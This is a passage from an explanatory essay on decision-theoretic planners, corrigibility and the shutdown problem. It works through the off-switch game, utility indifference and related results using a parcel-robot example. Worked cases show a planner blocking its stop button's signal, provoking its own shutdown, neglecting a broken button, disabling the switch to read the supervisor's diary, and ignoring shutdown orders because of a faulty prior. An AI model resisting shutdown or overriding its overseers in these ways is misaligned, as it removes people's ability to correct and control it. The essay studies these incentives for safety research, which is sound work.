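# Expected-utility planners with symbolic states and causal world models: how they can be controlled and explained

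## How a planner with a goal function and a causal model decides

An expected-utility planner is a computer system that uses a model of the world to estimate how well each available plan is likely to turn out, then chooses the plan with the highest average score. The idea comes from decision theory, the study of choice under uncertainty, and from the branch of artificial intelligence that deals with planning. The planners discussed here represent the world in named variables, use explicit rules about what causes what, and score results with a function written by people. Because these parts are open to inspection, it seems that a person could stop or correct the planner, and could ask why it did something and get a true answer. Both are hard to achieve with a system trained on large amounts of data. Whether either is possible here depends on exactly how the planner chooses.

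### States, causes, goals and averages

The planner represents the world as a symbolic state, a list of named variables with their values, such as "floor wet: yes". Boutilier, Dean and Hanks (2011) use an office robot as their example in *Decision-Theoretic Planning*, a survey that dates from 1999. The state records which of five places the robot is in, how tidy the laboratory is on a five-point scale, and four yes-or-no facts about mail and coffee. This gives 5 × 5 × 2⁴ = 400 possible states, and each additional yes-or-no variable doubles the number. Somebody has to choose the variables, and the planner cannot reason about anything they leave out.

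To predict the effects of its actions, the planner needs a causal model, which is a set of variables with rules for how they depend on their direct causes. *Subjective Causality* (Halpern and Piermont, 2024) defines these models in the form championed by the computer scientist Judea Pearl. Factors outside the model determine the *exogenous* variables, and equations inside it determine the rest, which are called *endogenous*. A *context* is a complete setting of the exogenous variables. If the equations contain no loops, each context determines exactly one value for every variable.

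An action is an *intervention*, which Pearl writes as do(Y = y). To compute its effect, the planner replaces the equation for Y with the constant y and leaves every other equation alone. Y's usual causes then no longer affect it, but Y still affects the variables that depend on it.

The goal function U gives each outcome a number. The expected utility of an intervention *a* is then the average of those numbers over contexts:

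$$EU(a) = \sum_{u} P(u)\, U\big(w(a,u)\big)$$

Here *u* ranges over the contexts, P(u) is the probability the planner gives to context *u*, and w(a,u) is the outcome the equations yield when the planner performs *a* in that context. The planner computes the expected utility of every option and chooses the one with the highest value. The equations are deterministic, so the only uncertainty in the formula is about which context holds.

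### The parcel

A robot must deliver a fragile parcel. An intact delivery adds 10 to utility, breakage subtracts 20, and each leg of the route subtracts 1. The robot can take a one-leg corridor or a three-leg detour. The detour is safe, and so is the corridor if its floor is dry. The floor is wet with probability p, and then a parcel taken through the corridor breaks half the time.

To apply the formula here, let two exogenous variables cover everything the robot cannot influence: whether the floor is wet, and whether the robot's footing would fail on a wet floor. The model then needs only one equation, under which the parcel breaks exactly when the robot takes the corridor, the floor is wet and the footing fails.

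| Floor | Footing on a wet floor | Probability | Corridor | Detour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| dry | would hold | (1 − p)/2 | 9 | 7 |
| dry | would fail | (1 − p)/2 | 9 | 7 |
| wet | holds | p/2 | 9 | 7 |
| wet | fails | p/2 | −21 | 7 |

The corridor scores 10 − 1 = 9 in three of the contexts and −20 − 1 = −21 in the last, so its expected utility is 9(1 − p/2) − 21(p/2) = 9 − 15p. The detour scores 7 in every context. At p = 0.2 the corridor's expected utility is 6, so the planner takes the detour. The two routes tie at p = 2/15 (about 0.133), and below that the planner takes the corridor.

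David Poole and Alan Mackworth show how to give utilities like "10" and "7" a meaning in *12.2 One-Off Decisions*, a section of their textbook on artint.info. They set the best outcome at 100 and the worst at 0, and place every other outcome by finding the gamble between best and worst that would be exactly as good. Their example is a very similar robot, which may fall down the stairs on the short way (probability 0.2) or the long way (0.01), and can wear pads that soften a fall. The short way with pads has the highest expected utility, 83, against 80.6 for the short way without pads and less than 80 for the long way with or without them.

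The parcel numbers can be read the same way. The best outcome is 9 and the worst is −21, so a slow, safe delivery at 7 lies 28/30 of the way up. By choosing these numbers, the designer has declared that a slow delivery that is certain to be safe is exactly as good as a fast one with a 6.7% risk of breakage. In the corridor the risk of breakage is p/2, which reaches 6.7% at p = 0.133. The switching point therefore expresses the designer's attitude to risk as a value of p.

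A bare goal, "the parcel arrives intact", would have left out that attitude. A planner that only maximised the probability of reaching this goal would take the detour whenever p is above zero, even if the detour were a thousand legs long. Poole and Mackworth make the same point elsewhere in *Artificial Intelligence: foundations of computational agents* with an agent that minimises its probability of injury in a car accident. It would never get into a car, and would avoid pavements and the ground floors of buildings.

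### Reading a sign and removing it

Suppose that a cleaner puts out a wet-floor sign on 90% of wet days and forgets it there on 5% of dry ones, and that p is still 0.2. (These percentages are invented.) When the robot sees the sign, the probability of a wet floor rises to about 0.82 and the corridor is worth −3.3. When it sees no sign, the probability drops to about 0.026 and the corridor is worth 8.6. A robot that looks first and then picks the better route averages 8.26, while one that cannot look gets 7. Being able to look is therefore worth 1.26, in the same units as the parcel. In *Planning and decision theory*, Haddawy and Rendell (1990) count it among the approach's attractions that a planner can directly compare what it would give up to get information with what it would gain from it.

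If the robot had an arm, it could also plan to remove the sign and then take the corridor. A planner whose model is only a table of how often things occur together would look up how often the floor is wet when no sign is standing, find 0.026, and score this plan at 8.6, higher than the detour. That score is wrong because removing the sign does not dry the floor. The robot can remove the sign only on days when it is up, and on those days the corridor is worth −3.3.

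A causal model prevents this mistake. The floor's wetness is a cause of the sign, so do(sign = absent) deletes the sign's equation and leaves the floor unchanged, and the probability that it is wet stays at 0.82. A richer table, with separate entries for signs that the robot itself took down, would also work once somebody had collected the data. But a planner has to score plans that nobody has tried yet, which have no recorded frequencies.

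Philosophers have argued for decades over a medical version of this case, in which smoking is harmless but a gene both gives people the urge to smoke and causes cancer. In Haddawy and Rendell's numbers, the probability of cancer is 0.9 among smokers and 0.1 among abstainers. Without cancer, smoking is worth 10 and abstaining 9; with cancer, smoking is worth 1 and abstaining 0. The one-point difference is the pleasure of smoking. A rule that weights outcomes by these conditional probabilities gives smoking an expected utility of 1.9 and abstaining 8.1. But abstaining doesn't change whether a person has the gene, so it loses the point of pleasure without lowering the risk of cancer.

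Pollock (2003), in *The Logical Foundations of Decision-Theoretic Planning in Autonomous Agents*, repairs the rule by letting effects run only forward in time. The planner keeps the background facts at the probabilities they had before the action, inserts the action, and works out what follows. This is close to how the "do" operator works on equations. It does not solve every problem. Haddawy and Rendell report that the philosopher Patrick Maher found sequences of choices in which, under causal decision theory, it can be better not to look at free evidence.

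### Two notations

An influence diagram is a drawing of such a problem, usually with rectangles for decisions, ovals for uncertain variables and a diamond for utility. The parcel diagram has a rectangle labelled "route", ovals labelled "floor", "sign" and "parcel", and a diamond labelled "payoff". Arrows run from the floor to the sign, and from the floor and the route to the parcel. Arrows also run to the payoff from the parcel, because breakage affects the payoff, and from the route, because each leg reduces it. If the robot can see the sign before choosing, another arrow runs from the sign to the route. *Agent Incentives* (2021) calls an arrow into a decision an information link, because it shows what information the planner has when it decides.

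The drawing has no arrow from the sign to the floor, which prevents the robot from making its mistake with the arm, but only if the arrows represent causation. *Agent Incentives* notes that arrows in influence diagrams need not be causal. Work on agents' incentives therefore uses the term *causal* influence diagram when every arrow represents a cause.

For choices that repeat over time, the standard tool is the Markov decision process. It consists of states, actions, a probability for each next state given the present state and action, and rewards. A rule that names an action for each state is a *policy*, and the planner looks for the policy with the highest expected total reward. What makes the process "Markov" is the assumption that the present state holds everything relevant to predicting the next one:

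$$\Pr(S^{t+1} \mid S^t, S^{t-1}, \dots, S^0) = \Pr(S^{t+1} \mid S^t)$$

In the parcel example, the state consists of the robot's position, the condition of the floor and the condition of the parcel. Each leg brings a reward of −1, and arrival brings 10 or −20. The planner can work backwards from the destination. On the detour, the robot's position is worth 9 with one leg left, 8 with two legs left, and 7 at the start.

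Boutilier and colleagues point out that the Markov assumption is a property of the model rather than of the world. If the robot's grip weakened with every leg it had walked, the designer could add "legs walked" to the state and the assumption would hold again, though the model would be larger. They also note that the transition probabilities are not strictly conditional probabilities, because the model gives no probability to the action itself. The action comes from outside the model, so in this respect a Markov decision process already treats actions as interventions. It does not do the same for the variables inside a state, so a designer who fills in the row for "remove the sign" from correlations alone can still build the robot's mistake into the table.

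Both notations allow for a planner that cannot see everything. Boutilier and colleagues' robot has a mail sensor that detects waiting mail 92% of the time and raises a false alarm 5% of the time. The robot must choose its actions based on what it has observed.

### Where the design comes from

Planning research and decision theory developed separately. In Haddawy and Rendell's account, most early planning programs descended from STRIPS, which Richard Fikes and Nils Nilsson built in 1971. STRIPS described the world in symbols and each action by its preconditions and the facts it makes true or false. It searched for a sequence of actions that ends in the goal, assuming that its description of the world included everything relevant and that every effect was predictable. A plan either reached the goal or didn't, so STRIPS could not represent a goal like "get to Tucson using as little fuel as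 possible".

Decision theory had the probabilities and utilities that symbolic planners lacked. In 1954 the statistician Leonard Savage proved that anyone whose preferences among acts satisfy seven axioms chooses as if maximising expected utility, for some probabilities and some utility function. Jerome Feldman and Robert Sproull combined decision theory with symbolic planning in 1977 by adding costs, probabilities and utilities to the STRIPS representation, and tested the result on a toy problem about a monkey and bananas. Influence diagrams came from decision analysis, and *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams. Part I* (2019) credits them to Ronald Howard and James Matheson in 1984.

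A goal gives a planner a stopping point, but expected utility does not, because an action's consequences continue indefinitely and any sequence of actions counts as a possible plan. Haddawy and Rendell call pure expected-utility planning unacceptable for realistic problems and suggest restoring symbolic goals to shorten the search, which means the planner may miss what happens just past its horizon. Pollock goes further and argues that "the optimal plan" is not even well defined outside toy examples. The parcel case shows the difficulty even without accepting his full claim. The robot could also wait for the floor to dry or fetch a mop, but the designer listed only two routes, so the planner can only show that the detour is the better of those two.

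### What preferences reveal about a causal model

Savage's theorem requires the states of the world to be causally independent of the acts. This restriction matters for planners because their acts can change the state of the world, as when a robot mops a floor. Halpern and Piermont prove a counterpart in which acts are interventions and a causal model determines their effects.

The theorem concerns a decision maker about whom we know only which of any two interventions it prefers, including conditional ones such as "if the sign is up, dry the floor; otherwise do nothing". According to the theorem, these preferences satisfy five axioms if and only if there exist a causal model, a probability over contexts and a utility over outcomes such that the decision maker weakly prefers intervention A to intervention B exactly when the expected utility of A is at least that of B.

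One axiom, cancellation, is a general consistency condition. If two lists of actions prescribe the same interventions equally often in every state, the preferences between them must balance. The other four axioms require the preferences to reflect a causal structure. Without any intervention, each context has at most one possible outcome. Every intervention leaves each other variable with some value, setting a variable to the value it already has changes nothing, and there are no causal cycles.

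A decision maker's indifference between options can reveal its causal beliefs. For example, it might be offered the chance to dry the floor, and then a guarantee that the parcel will also be intact. If it sees no advantage in adding the guarantee, it is choosing as if drying the floor already keeps the parcel intact.

A causal model can't be fully inferred from choices when the decision maker is indifferent between some of the options. The parcel robot's goal function puts no value on the sign, so the robot is indifferent between only drying the floor, drying it and removing the sign, and drying it and putting up a sign. Its choices between interventions therefore can't show whether, in its model, a dry floor would make the sign go away. Halpern and Piermont show that the causal model is unique exactly when preferences satisfy a stronger axiom, which in effect rules out such indifference.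 This is one argument for writing the model down instead of trying to infer it from behaviour.

The axiom of one outcome per context requires the decision maker to be certain of the causal equations and uncertain only about the context. The parcel robot meets this requirement because it does not know whether the floor is wet but is certain of what a wet floor does. If a robot were unsure whether water makes it slip, the model would have to represent that uncertainty as another exogenous variable. The axioms also do not guarantee that the recovered model is true, because they require only that the decision maker's preferences be consistent, and consistent preferences can be based on false beliefs.

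### Controllable and explainable

A planner's supervisor is the person who may stop, correct or question it. A planner is *controllable* if the supervisor can stop, redirect or correct it, and the planner does not act to prevent this. Much of the literature uses *corrigibility* to mean that a planner tolerates or assists correction. *Math for AI Safety* (Levine, 2026) uses a related term, calling an AI system *steerable* if people can change its behaviour predictably with simple interventions while it runs. This definition does not cover resistance, which causes most of the trouble with expected-utility planners.

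A planner is *explainable* if it can give reasons for a choice that accurately describe how it made the choice and that a person can use. Langley (2019), in *Explainable, Normative, and Justified Agency*, similarly asks for an agent that can give the reasons for its activities on request. He rejects plausible stories composed after the fact and concludes that the agent must make its decisions transparently, which in his view excludes opaque policies learned from large training sets.

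An explicit goal function and model look well suited to both demands. If the supervisor thinks the robot too careless, she can raise the cost of breakage from 20 to 50. The corridor is then worth 9 − 30p, so she knows before the robot moves that it will switch to the detour once p exceeds 0.067. She can also use the diagram to find possible problems. *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (2022) describes how causal influence diagrams help to identify the variables that an agent has an incentive to control. A robot with a mop has an incentive to control the state of the floor, because the floor affects the parcel and the parcel affects the payoff. The explanation "the detour scores 7 and the corridor 6, because a fifth of the time the floor is wet" is the actual computation. Langley thinks that numeric functions show such trade-offs well, while symbolic goals give a chain of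 actions an end point that people recognise, and he finds combinations of the two promising.

None of this makes the planner accept a correction. The goal function assigns utility to delivering parcels and has no term for the supervisor's wishes. If she stops the robot halfway, it doesn't get the 10 units of utility for the delivery, which may give it an incentive to prevent her from stopping it (the shutdown problem). If the diagram includes the stop button, it can show this incentive but not remove it.

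The reasons can also be true and still mislead. Levine's example is a drone with a harmless goal, delivering pizza, and a map that labels a highway as the destination. The parcel robot can fail in the same way. If its model sets p at 0.05 but the floor is wet half the time, it computes 8.25 for the corridor and sets off, although the corridor's true value is 1.5. Its explanation would be that 8.25 is more than 7, which accurately describes how it chose. A supervisor could catch the error only if the explanation also included the 0.05 and she knew something about the floor. A planner might also have only bounds on p rather than a single number.

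Size is a more ordinary obstacle to explaining a decision. With thirty yes-or-no variables, the planner has over a billion states, and a full printout of its calculation would be accurate but too long to be useful. According to Langley, the agent must record the alternatives it considered and why it preferred one, store that record where it can find it again, match it to the question, and give no more detail than the question needs. A planner that keeps only the winning route, with its value of 7, has discarded the alternative's value of 6, which it needs to explain the choice.

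## The off-switch game: a planner unsure of its goal

The parcel robot has an incentive to keep its supervisor away from the stop button. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) aims to remove this incentive by having the planner maximise the supervisor's own utility. The planner has only a probability distribution over that utility, and it treats her behaviour as evidence about it. Researchers call this an *assistance game*, in which a person and a machine share one payoff and only the person knows what it is.

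The change makes the planner somewhat less transparent. The designer now writes down a range of possible goal functions with a probability for each, rather than just one, so an accurate explanation of the planner's choice has to include those probabilities.

### Why the planner waits

The planner moves first and has three options. It can act at once, bypassing the supervisor, which gives her a utility of U. It can switch itself off, which gives her 0. Or it can defer by announcing the action and waiting while she either lets it go ahead (U) or switches the planner off (0). Only the supervisor knows U.

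Suppose the parcel robot has found a shortcut through a meeting room. The shortcut is worth +10 to the supervisor if she doesn't mind it and −10 if she does. The robot gives a probability of 0.6 that she doesn't mind. Taking the shortcut without consulting her is worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2, and switching off is worth 0. A rational supervisor, meaning one who always picks what is better for her, would allow the shortcut if she didn't mind it and stop the robot if she did, so deferring to her is worth 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6.

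The general result takes one more step. A rational supervisor turns U into max(U, 0), so deferring is worth the average of max(U, 0). Whatever U turns out to be, max(U, 0) is at least U and at least 0, and therefore

$$E[\max(U,0)] \;\ge\; \max(E[U],\,0).$$

The right-hand side is the best the planner can do without her. The two sides are equal if the planner is already sure which way she would decide. Otherwise deferring is strictly better, and its advantage is the smaller of the expected harm she prevents (0.4 × 10 = 4) and the expected benefit she allows (0.6 × 10 = 6). In the example, deferring is worth 6 and the best the planner can do without her is worth 2, so the advantage is 4.

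Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compare this to the theorem that free information never has negative expected value. The robot that could look at the wet-floor sign gained 1.26 by looking first. Here the supervisor's decision provides the information, and the robot gains 4 by waiting for it.

Ordinary planners miss this gain because they replace the distribution over possible rewards with its average. This simplification is usually harmless. In a Markov decision process, it does not change the planner's behavior, provided that the planner can never learn more about the reward. A robot that made this replacement would treat the shortcut as worth exactly 2, so it would expect to learn nothing from the supervisor.

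The result also needs her decision to depend on U. If the planner models her as a random event, like lightning striking the power supply, then deferring is worth 2 times the probability that she lets it proceed, which is at most 2.

### A supervisor who makes mistakes

If the supervisor chooses wrongly with probability e, whether the shortcut is good or bad for her, she allows a good one with probability 1 − e and a bad one with probability e. Deferring is then worth 6(1 − e) − 4e = 6 − 10e. Acting is worth 2, so deferring is better only when e is below 0.4. At e = 0.5 she chooses at random, and deferring is worth 1.

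Let q be the planner's probability that the action is good, and keep the stakes at plus or minus 10. Acting is worth 20q − 10 and deferring is worth 10(q − e), so the planner prefers deferring to acting exactly when e is below the threshold 1 − q, which is the probability that acting would be a mistake. The planner therefore defers when it rates the supervisor as less likely to be wrong than itself (q must also be above e, or the planner would switch itself off instead of deferring).

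So the planner has less reason to defer as it learns. A robot that has watched its supervisor for a month and reached q = 0.95 defers only if she errs less than 5% of the time. In the limit, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove, a planner certain of U finds deferring optimal only if its supervisor is perfectly rational. They defend this consequence with the example of a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool, which should not offer its passenger an off switch. The example is convincing because everyone agrees that the car knows better. But a supervisor who reaches for the switch because she suspects a fault in the planner does not agree that it knows better, and the planner's confidence in its own judgement may be part of the fault.

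A planner that overrides her could at least explain, briefly and truthfully, that it estimated her chance of error at 10% and its own at 5%. She could dispute both figures, but only after the robot had entered the meeting room.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also treat a supervisor whose mistakes become rarer as the stakes rise. She lets the action proceed with probability 1/(1 + exp(−U/β)), where β measures how erratic she is. With stakes of 10, her error rate stays below 0.4 as long as β is below about 24.7. If the planner's belief about U follows a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ², the advantage of deferring is

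$$\Delta = \sigma^2\, E[\pi'(U)] - |\mu|\,\Pr(C).$$

Here π′(U) is the rate at which her probability of letting the action proceed rises with U, and C is the event that she overrules the planner's best guess. The first term is the gain from her interventions depending on U, and it grows with the planner's uncertainty. The second term is the planner's expected loss if her interventions were random.

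A designer who makes the planner more unsure than the evidence warrants, so that it defers more often, can lower the average value of its decisions. Suppose the evidence supports q = 0.95 and the supervisor errs 10% of the time, so that acting is worth 9 and deferring 8.5. If the designer sets q at 0.6, the planner defers and loses an average of half a unit each time. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues calculate that average value peaks when the planner's uncertainty matches what the evidence warrants, and that the loss from exaggerating it grows faster when the planner has more actions to choose from.

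### Other models of human error

The normal distribution and the formula with β are convenient choices, and Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues (2017), in *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game*, show that neither is necessary. With only two options, a mistake can only consist in taking the worse one. They therefore represent a fallible supervisor as a perfectly rational player whose utility function sometimes has its sign reversed. The planner's best move then depends on five numbers: the probability that the action is good, the average gain if it is good (g), the average loss if it is bad (ℓ, a negative number), and the probabilities that she decides correctly in the good case (r₊) and in the bad case (r₋). Deferring is worth

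$$P(U\ge 0)\,r_+\,g \;+\; P(U<0)\,(1-r_-)\,\ell.$$

The second term of the printed theorem has r₋, but the proof has 1 − r₋. The proof is right, because a loss occurs only when the human allows a bad action.

Separating the two kinds of mistake matters in practice. A cautious supervisor might stop every bad shortcut but also a third of the good ones, while a permissive supervisor might allow every good shortcut and half of the bad ones. Both are wrong 20% of the time, and if a good shortcut is worth 10 and a bad one −10, deferring to either supervisor is worth 4. If a bad shortcut is worth −40 instead, deferring is still worth 4 with the cautious supervisor but −2 with the permissive one, so the robot would switch itself off rather than ask the permissive supervisor.

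Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025) object in *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* that a human who minimises her own utility is unrealistic, and that the planner in this version never learns what she prefers. The second objection is more serious. The first seems to me to apply only if the reversed utility is read as a description of her psychology, since with two options it is just a way to represent her errors.

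 Their own version gives the planner something to learn from. Before the game begins, the supervisor sends a message, which is a list of choices she has made between pairs of options. The planner uses the list to estimate her utility function, together with a measure of how uncertain the estimate is. The supervisor is *boundedly rational*: she has trouble telling similar options apart, so her choices are noisy. They restate and extend the results in *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025), and four cases cover the basic game:

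| Supervisor | Planner certain of her utility | Planner uncertain of it |
|---|---|---|
| Rational | deferring ties with the best alternative | deferring is always optimal |
| Boundedly rational | deferring is never optimal | deferring is optimal if its expected payoff is highest |

When the supervisor is fallible, uncertainty about her utility is necessary for the robot to defer but does not guarantee that it will. A robot that has reduced its belief to the single figure 2 values deferring at 2(1 − e), which is less than the 2 it expects from acting whenever the error rate e is above zero. A robot that keeps both possibilities in its model values deferring at 6 − 10e, so it prefers to defer only when e is below 0.4.

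Benavoli and colleagues checked this by comparing four ways of estimating the utility function in 1,000 simulated games, each with a message of 30 noisy choices. The method that produced only a single best estimate, as a standard neural network does, never led the planner to defer. The other three kept some measure of uncertainty and led to similar decisions, even though some approximations were crude.

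Benavoli and colleagues also show that if communication reduces utility at all, a planner certain of its supervisor's utility function never defers, even to a supervisor who makes no mistakes, because it has nothing to gain by asking. The uncertain robot would still ask a perfect supervisor about the shortcut if asking reduced utility by up to 4. The researchers also consider a supervisor with two standards that she cannot trade off, such as speed and quiet. If the planner forces her to choose between a fast route and a quiet one, she may pick differently on different days. The planner would treat this as error and defer to her less. Benavoli and colleagues propose letting her answer that she cannot rank the two.

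### A planner with the wrong prior

All these results assume that the planner's probabilities are right, or at least that the truth is among the possibilities it considers. Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, examines what happens when a programmer has made a mistake. (CIRL, cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, is the framework from which the off-switch game comes.)

In his example, a risky path gives the human either +2 or −50, with equal probability, and a safe path gives 1. The robot does not know which value the risky path has. In one robot out of ten, a sign error turns the −50 into +54. The faulty robot is still uncertain about the human's preferences, as the theory says it should be, but both values it considers possible, +2 and +54, favour the risky path, so it takes that path whatever the human orders. One time in twenty, the robot is faulty and the true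 value is −50, which contributes −2.5 to the human's average payoff. Since no game can give the human more than 2, the average payoff is negative whatever strategy the human uses.

Adding a shutdown instruction changes nothing, because the faulty robot computes that obeying it would forfeit a reward. For comparison, Carey considers a robot hard-coded to shut down when told. The human can then order the safe path and shut down any robot that disobeys, which gives an average of 0.9. This protection fails if the robot can find a route on which the instruction never reaches it.

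Carey notes that an erroneous prior causes the same trouble. In the meeting-room example, suppose the designer overlooked the possibility that the supervisor minds, so the robot gives the −10 outcome a probability of zero. It values acting at 10 and deferring at 10(1 − e), so it acts whenever e is above zero. If she manages to press the switch anyway, the robot concludes that she pressed by mistake, because Bayes' rule multiplies the prior probability by the strength of the evidence, and a prior of zero stays at zero however many times she presses. If she in fact minds 40% of the time and errs 10% of the time, the robot earns 2 on average by acting but would earn 5 by deferring.

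Even with a prior of one in a thousand that she minds, the robot could correct its belief if it observed enough presses. With e at 0.1, each press multiplies the odds that she minds by nine, provided her mistakes are independent. After three presses the probability is about 42% and the robot defers. But with a prior that low, the robot does not wait to see whether she presses at all.

Smitha Milli and colleagues proposed a safeguard against wrong models. The robot follows human orders for a trial period, checks how well its model predicts them, and defers to the human permanently if the predictions are poor. Carey's counterexample is a robot whose model treats two different actions as one. The human always orders the better action, but the robot can't tell the two apart, so it predicts every order correctly, passes the test, and then performs the worse action forever. A planner with symbolic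 states can fail in the same way if its variables are too coarse.

Carey does not dispute the theorems, but he objects that a shutdown button is meant for cases where everything else has failed, so it should not depend on a correct prior, reward function and list of actions. He would prefer a small shutdown module that engineers can verify separately, in a planner with no incentive to remove it, and he thinks such a system can be described within the same framework. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues leave misspecification to future work. Others have looked for ways to control an agent that do not rely on its uncertainty about preferences. *The Oversight Game* (2025) models when a person with limited capacity should oversee an agent, without requiring the agent to infer her reward function, and Benavoli and colleagues give the shutdown instruction strict priority over every other task.

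### When the two sides see different things

In the original game the supervisor knows everything the planner knows. Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024), in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, drop this assumption while keeping a perfectly rational supervisor and a shared payoff. In their main example a person asks an assistant to delete some files. Her operating system is version 1.0 or 2.0, which only she can see. The assistant obtains a piece of code that works on one version or the other, and only the assistant can see which. The four combinations are equally likely, and running the code pays as follows:

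| Her system | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the assistant always waits, she has to decide without knowing the code. She stops it on version 1.0, where the average payoff is −1, and lets it run on version 2.0, where the average is +2. The average over all four cases is then (−1 + 5)/4 = 1.

The pair can do better if the assistant runs legacy code without asking and waits only when the code is modern. She then stops modern code on version 1.0 and allows it on version 2.0, for an average of (3 − 1 + 5)/4 = 7/4. This is the unique best pair of policies, but in one case out of four the assistant runs code that she would have stopped had she seen what the assistant saw.

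Garber and colleagues prove that whichever side knows everything the other knows can safely make all the decisions. Between these two cases, the assistant may defer less when the supervisor knows more. In a variant with three system versions, the assistant always waits if the supervisor can see only the first digit of the version number, and the average payoff is 1. If she can see the whole number, the best policies have the assistant wait for one kind of code and run the other immediately, and the average rises to 4/3. Her extra knowledge makes her decisions about the first kind more valuable, and she can now also infer from the assistant's waiting which kind of code it has.

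When the assistant can report everything it has observed, there is always an optimal policy in which it defers every time. In the first example, one word, "legacy" or "modern", would be enough, and the supervisor could then achieve an average of 2. So a planner that can tell its supervisor everything it has seen loses nothing by deferring to her, which ties control to explanation more closely than the original game does. When the assistant can report only part of what it has observed, more communication can make it defer less. Garber and colleagues construct games in which adding a single possible message takes the assistant from always waiting to almost never waiting.

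The assistant avoids the switch only when doing so maximises the human's payoff. The paper argues that this avoidance still matters because the payoff in the model may not capture everything she cares about, so the policy that maximises it may not be the one she would want. The paper also acknowledges that its game lasts one round and that asking carries no penalty, and it leaves open how often such examples arise in practice.

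### Assumptions about choice and learning

In *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* (2025), the philosopher Sven Neth gives two reasons why a planner unsure of its goal might still not defer to its supervisor. The planner might not value learning, and even if it does, it might not be certain of learning what the supervisor actually prefers.

The first reason concerns the planner's decision rule. The theorem about free information assumes a planner that maximises expected utility and updates its beliefs in the standard way, and philosophers dispute whether rationality requires either. In Maher's cases, causal decision theory can favour ignoring free evidence. Attitudes to risk can also lead a planner to reject free information. For example, a planner that starts from the worst outcome and weights each possible improvement by the square of its probability is very cautious. If the supervisor errs 30%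 of the time, an expected-utility planner values deferring at 3 and defers. The cautious planner, with the same beliefs and possible goals, values it at about −0.5 and switches itself off.

This difference disappears if the supervisor never errs. Deferring is then at least as good as the alternatives for every value of U, so any rule that respects dominance will rank it at least as high. The choice of rule matters when she can err, as real supervisors can.

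Neth's second reason has a precise counterpart in *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026), which identifies a limit on what a planner can infer from a person's actions when the same action is best under two goals. Suppose the supervisor carries a parcel herself and takes the detour. The detour is her only good route if she minds people crossing the meeting room, but if she doesn't mind, she is equally happy with either route. A robot that began with even odds would now assign a probability of 2/3 to her minding, and this observation can't raise it further even if she never makes a mistake.

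A planner that does value learning may also find a better source of information about its goal than the supervisor. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues note an important limitation of their model: the supervisor's decision about the switch is the only source of information about the goal. Suppose the robot can also read her diary, which reliably shows whether she minds. If she errs 10% of the time, deferring to her is worth 5, while disabling the switch, reading the diary and then deciding is worth 6.

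## The shutdown button: what follows from a fixed goal

The planner in the off-switch game defers because it is unsure what its supervisor wants, a reason that a planner with a single fixed goal function lacks. The fixed-goal planner treats the stop button as one more variable in its causal model and decides what to do about it the same way it chooses a route.

Suppose the parcel robot is about to take the detour, which is worth 7. The supervisor carries a remote stop button, and the robot assigns a probability of 0.3 to her pressing it during the run. A stopped run is worth 0. Before leaving, the robot can block the button's signal, which lowers its utility by 1. If it leaves the button alone, its expected utility is 0.7 × 7 + 0.3 × 0 = 4.9. Blocking the signal gives 7 − 1 = 6, so the robot blocks it.

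The goal function has no term for survival, but the robot still has a reason to disable the shutdown button. The supervisor presses it 30% of the time, and a press would lose the robot 7 units, so the expected loss is 2.1 units. Disabling the button loses only 1. The robot would leave the button alone if she pressed it less than one time in seven, so using the button more often gives the robot more reason to disable it. The robot is still explainable. If she asks why it blocked the signal, it can truthfully answer that it expected 6 units from blocking it and 4.9 from leaving it alone.

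### What a corrigible planner would do

Nate Soares, Benja Fallenstein, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Stuart Armstrong introduced the word "corrigibility" in 2015. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad, 2026) restates their broad definition, under which a corrigible system tolerates or assists correction, does not manipulate or deceive its programmers, tends to repair safety measures that break, and preserves the programmers' ability to correct it as it changes.

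They also set narrower conditions for a planner with a shutdown button, which Nayebi (2025), in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, paraphrases:

1. The planner shuts down when someone presses the button.
2. It has no incentive to stop people from pressing the button.
3. It has no incentive to press the button itself or to cause a press.
4. Any agents it builds also respect shutdown commands.
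5. Otherwise it maximises its intended utility function as usual.

The parcel robot violates the second condition. A designer could try to repair this by changing what a stopped run is worth.

### Paying the planner when it stops

Armstrong proposed this repair in 2010 under the name *utility indifference*. The designer adds to the goal function a reward that the planner receives if the supervisor stops it, and sets the reward equal to what the planner expected from carrying on. For the detour, that is 7. The table compares three such rewards. The last column shows the case where the robot can also give up 1 unit to make sure that she presses the button, for example by parking across her doorway.

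| Payment when stopped | Leave the button alone | Block the signal | Provoke a press |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.9 | 6 | −1 |
| 7 | 7 | 6 | 6 |
| 9 | 7.6 | 6 | 8 |

With a reward of 7, the robot neither gains nor loses when someone presses the button, so it won't give up anything to influence the button. With a reward of 9, its best plan is to park across the doorway, and the parcel isn't delivered.

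The right compensation for being shut down rises with each leg, because the value of carrying on rises. On the last leg it is 9, so a robot with a fixed compensation of 7 would lose 2 if she stopped it. If it considers a press 30% likely, it would give up to 0.6 of utility to block the press. The planner can avoid this by recalculating the compensation at each step from its own model. Because the compensation then matches the planner's estimate, a wrong belief about the floor does not by itself bring back the incentive to block.

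But an indifferent robot has no reason to maintain the button either. If the button's battery is flat and replacing it would lower the robot's utility by 0.1, the robot gets 6.9 by replacing it and 7 by leaving it flat, so it leaves it flat. Nayebi adds that utility indifference doesn't ensure that the planner will be honest or that its successors will also be indifferent. Indifference also makes the planner's explanations a little stranger, since a true account of why the robot left the button alone has to include 7 units of utility for a parcel that might never arrive.

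### Thornley's theorems

The parcel calculation uses expected utility, so one might hope to escape the problem by building a planner that chooses in some other way. Thornley (2024), in *The shutdown problem*, shows that the problem extends much further. He considers an agent with three options. It can leave the button alone, try to prevent a press, which lowers the probability of one, or try to cause a press, which raises it. The options differ only in these probabilities. Thorstad counts six assumptions behind the first theorem:

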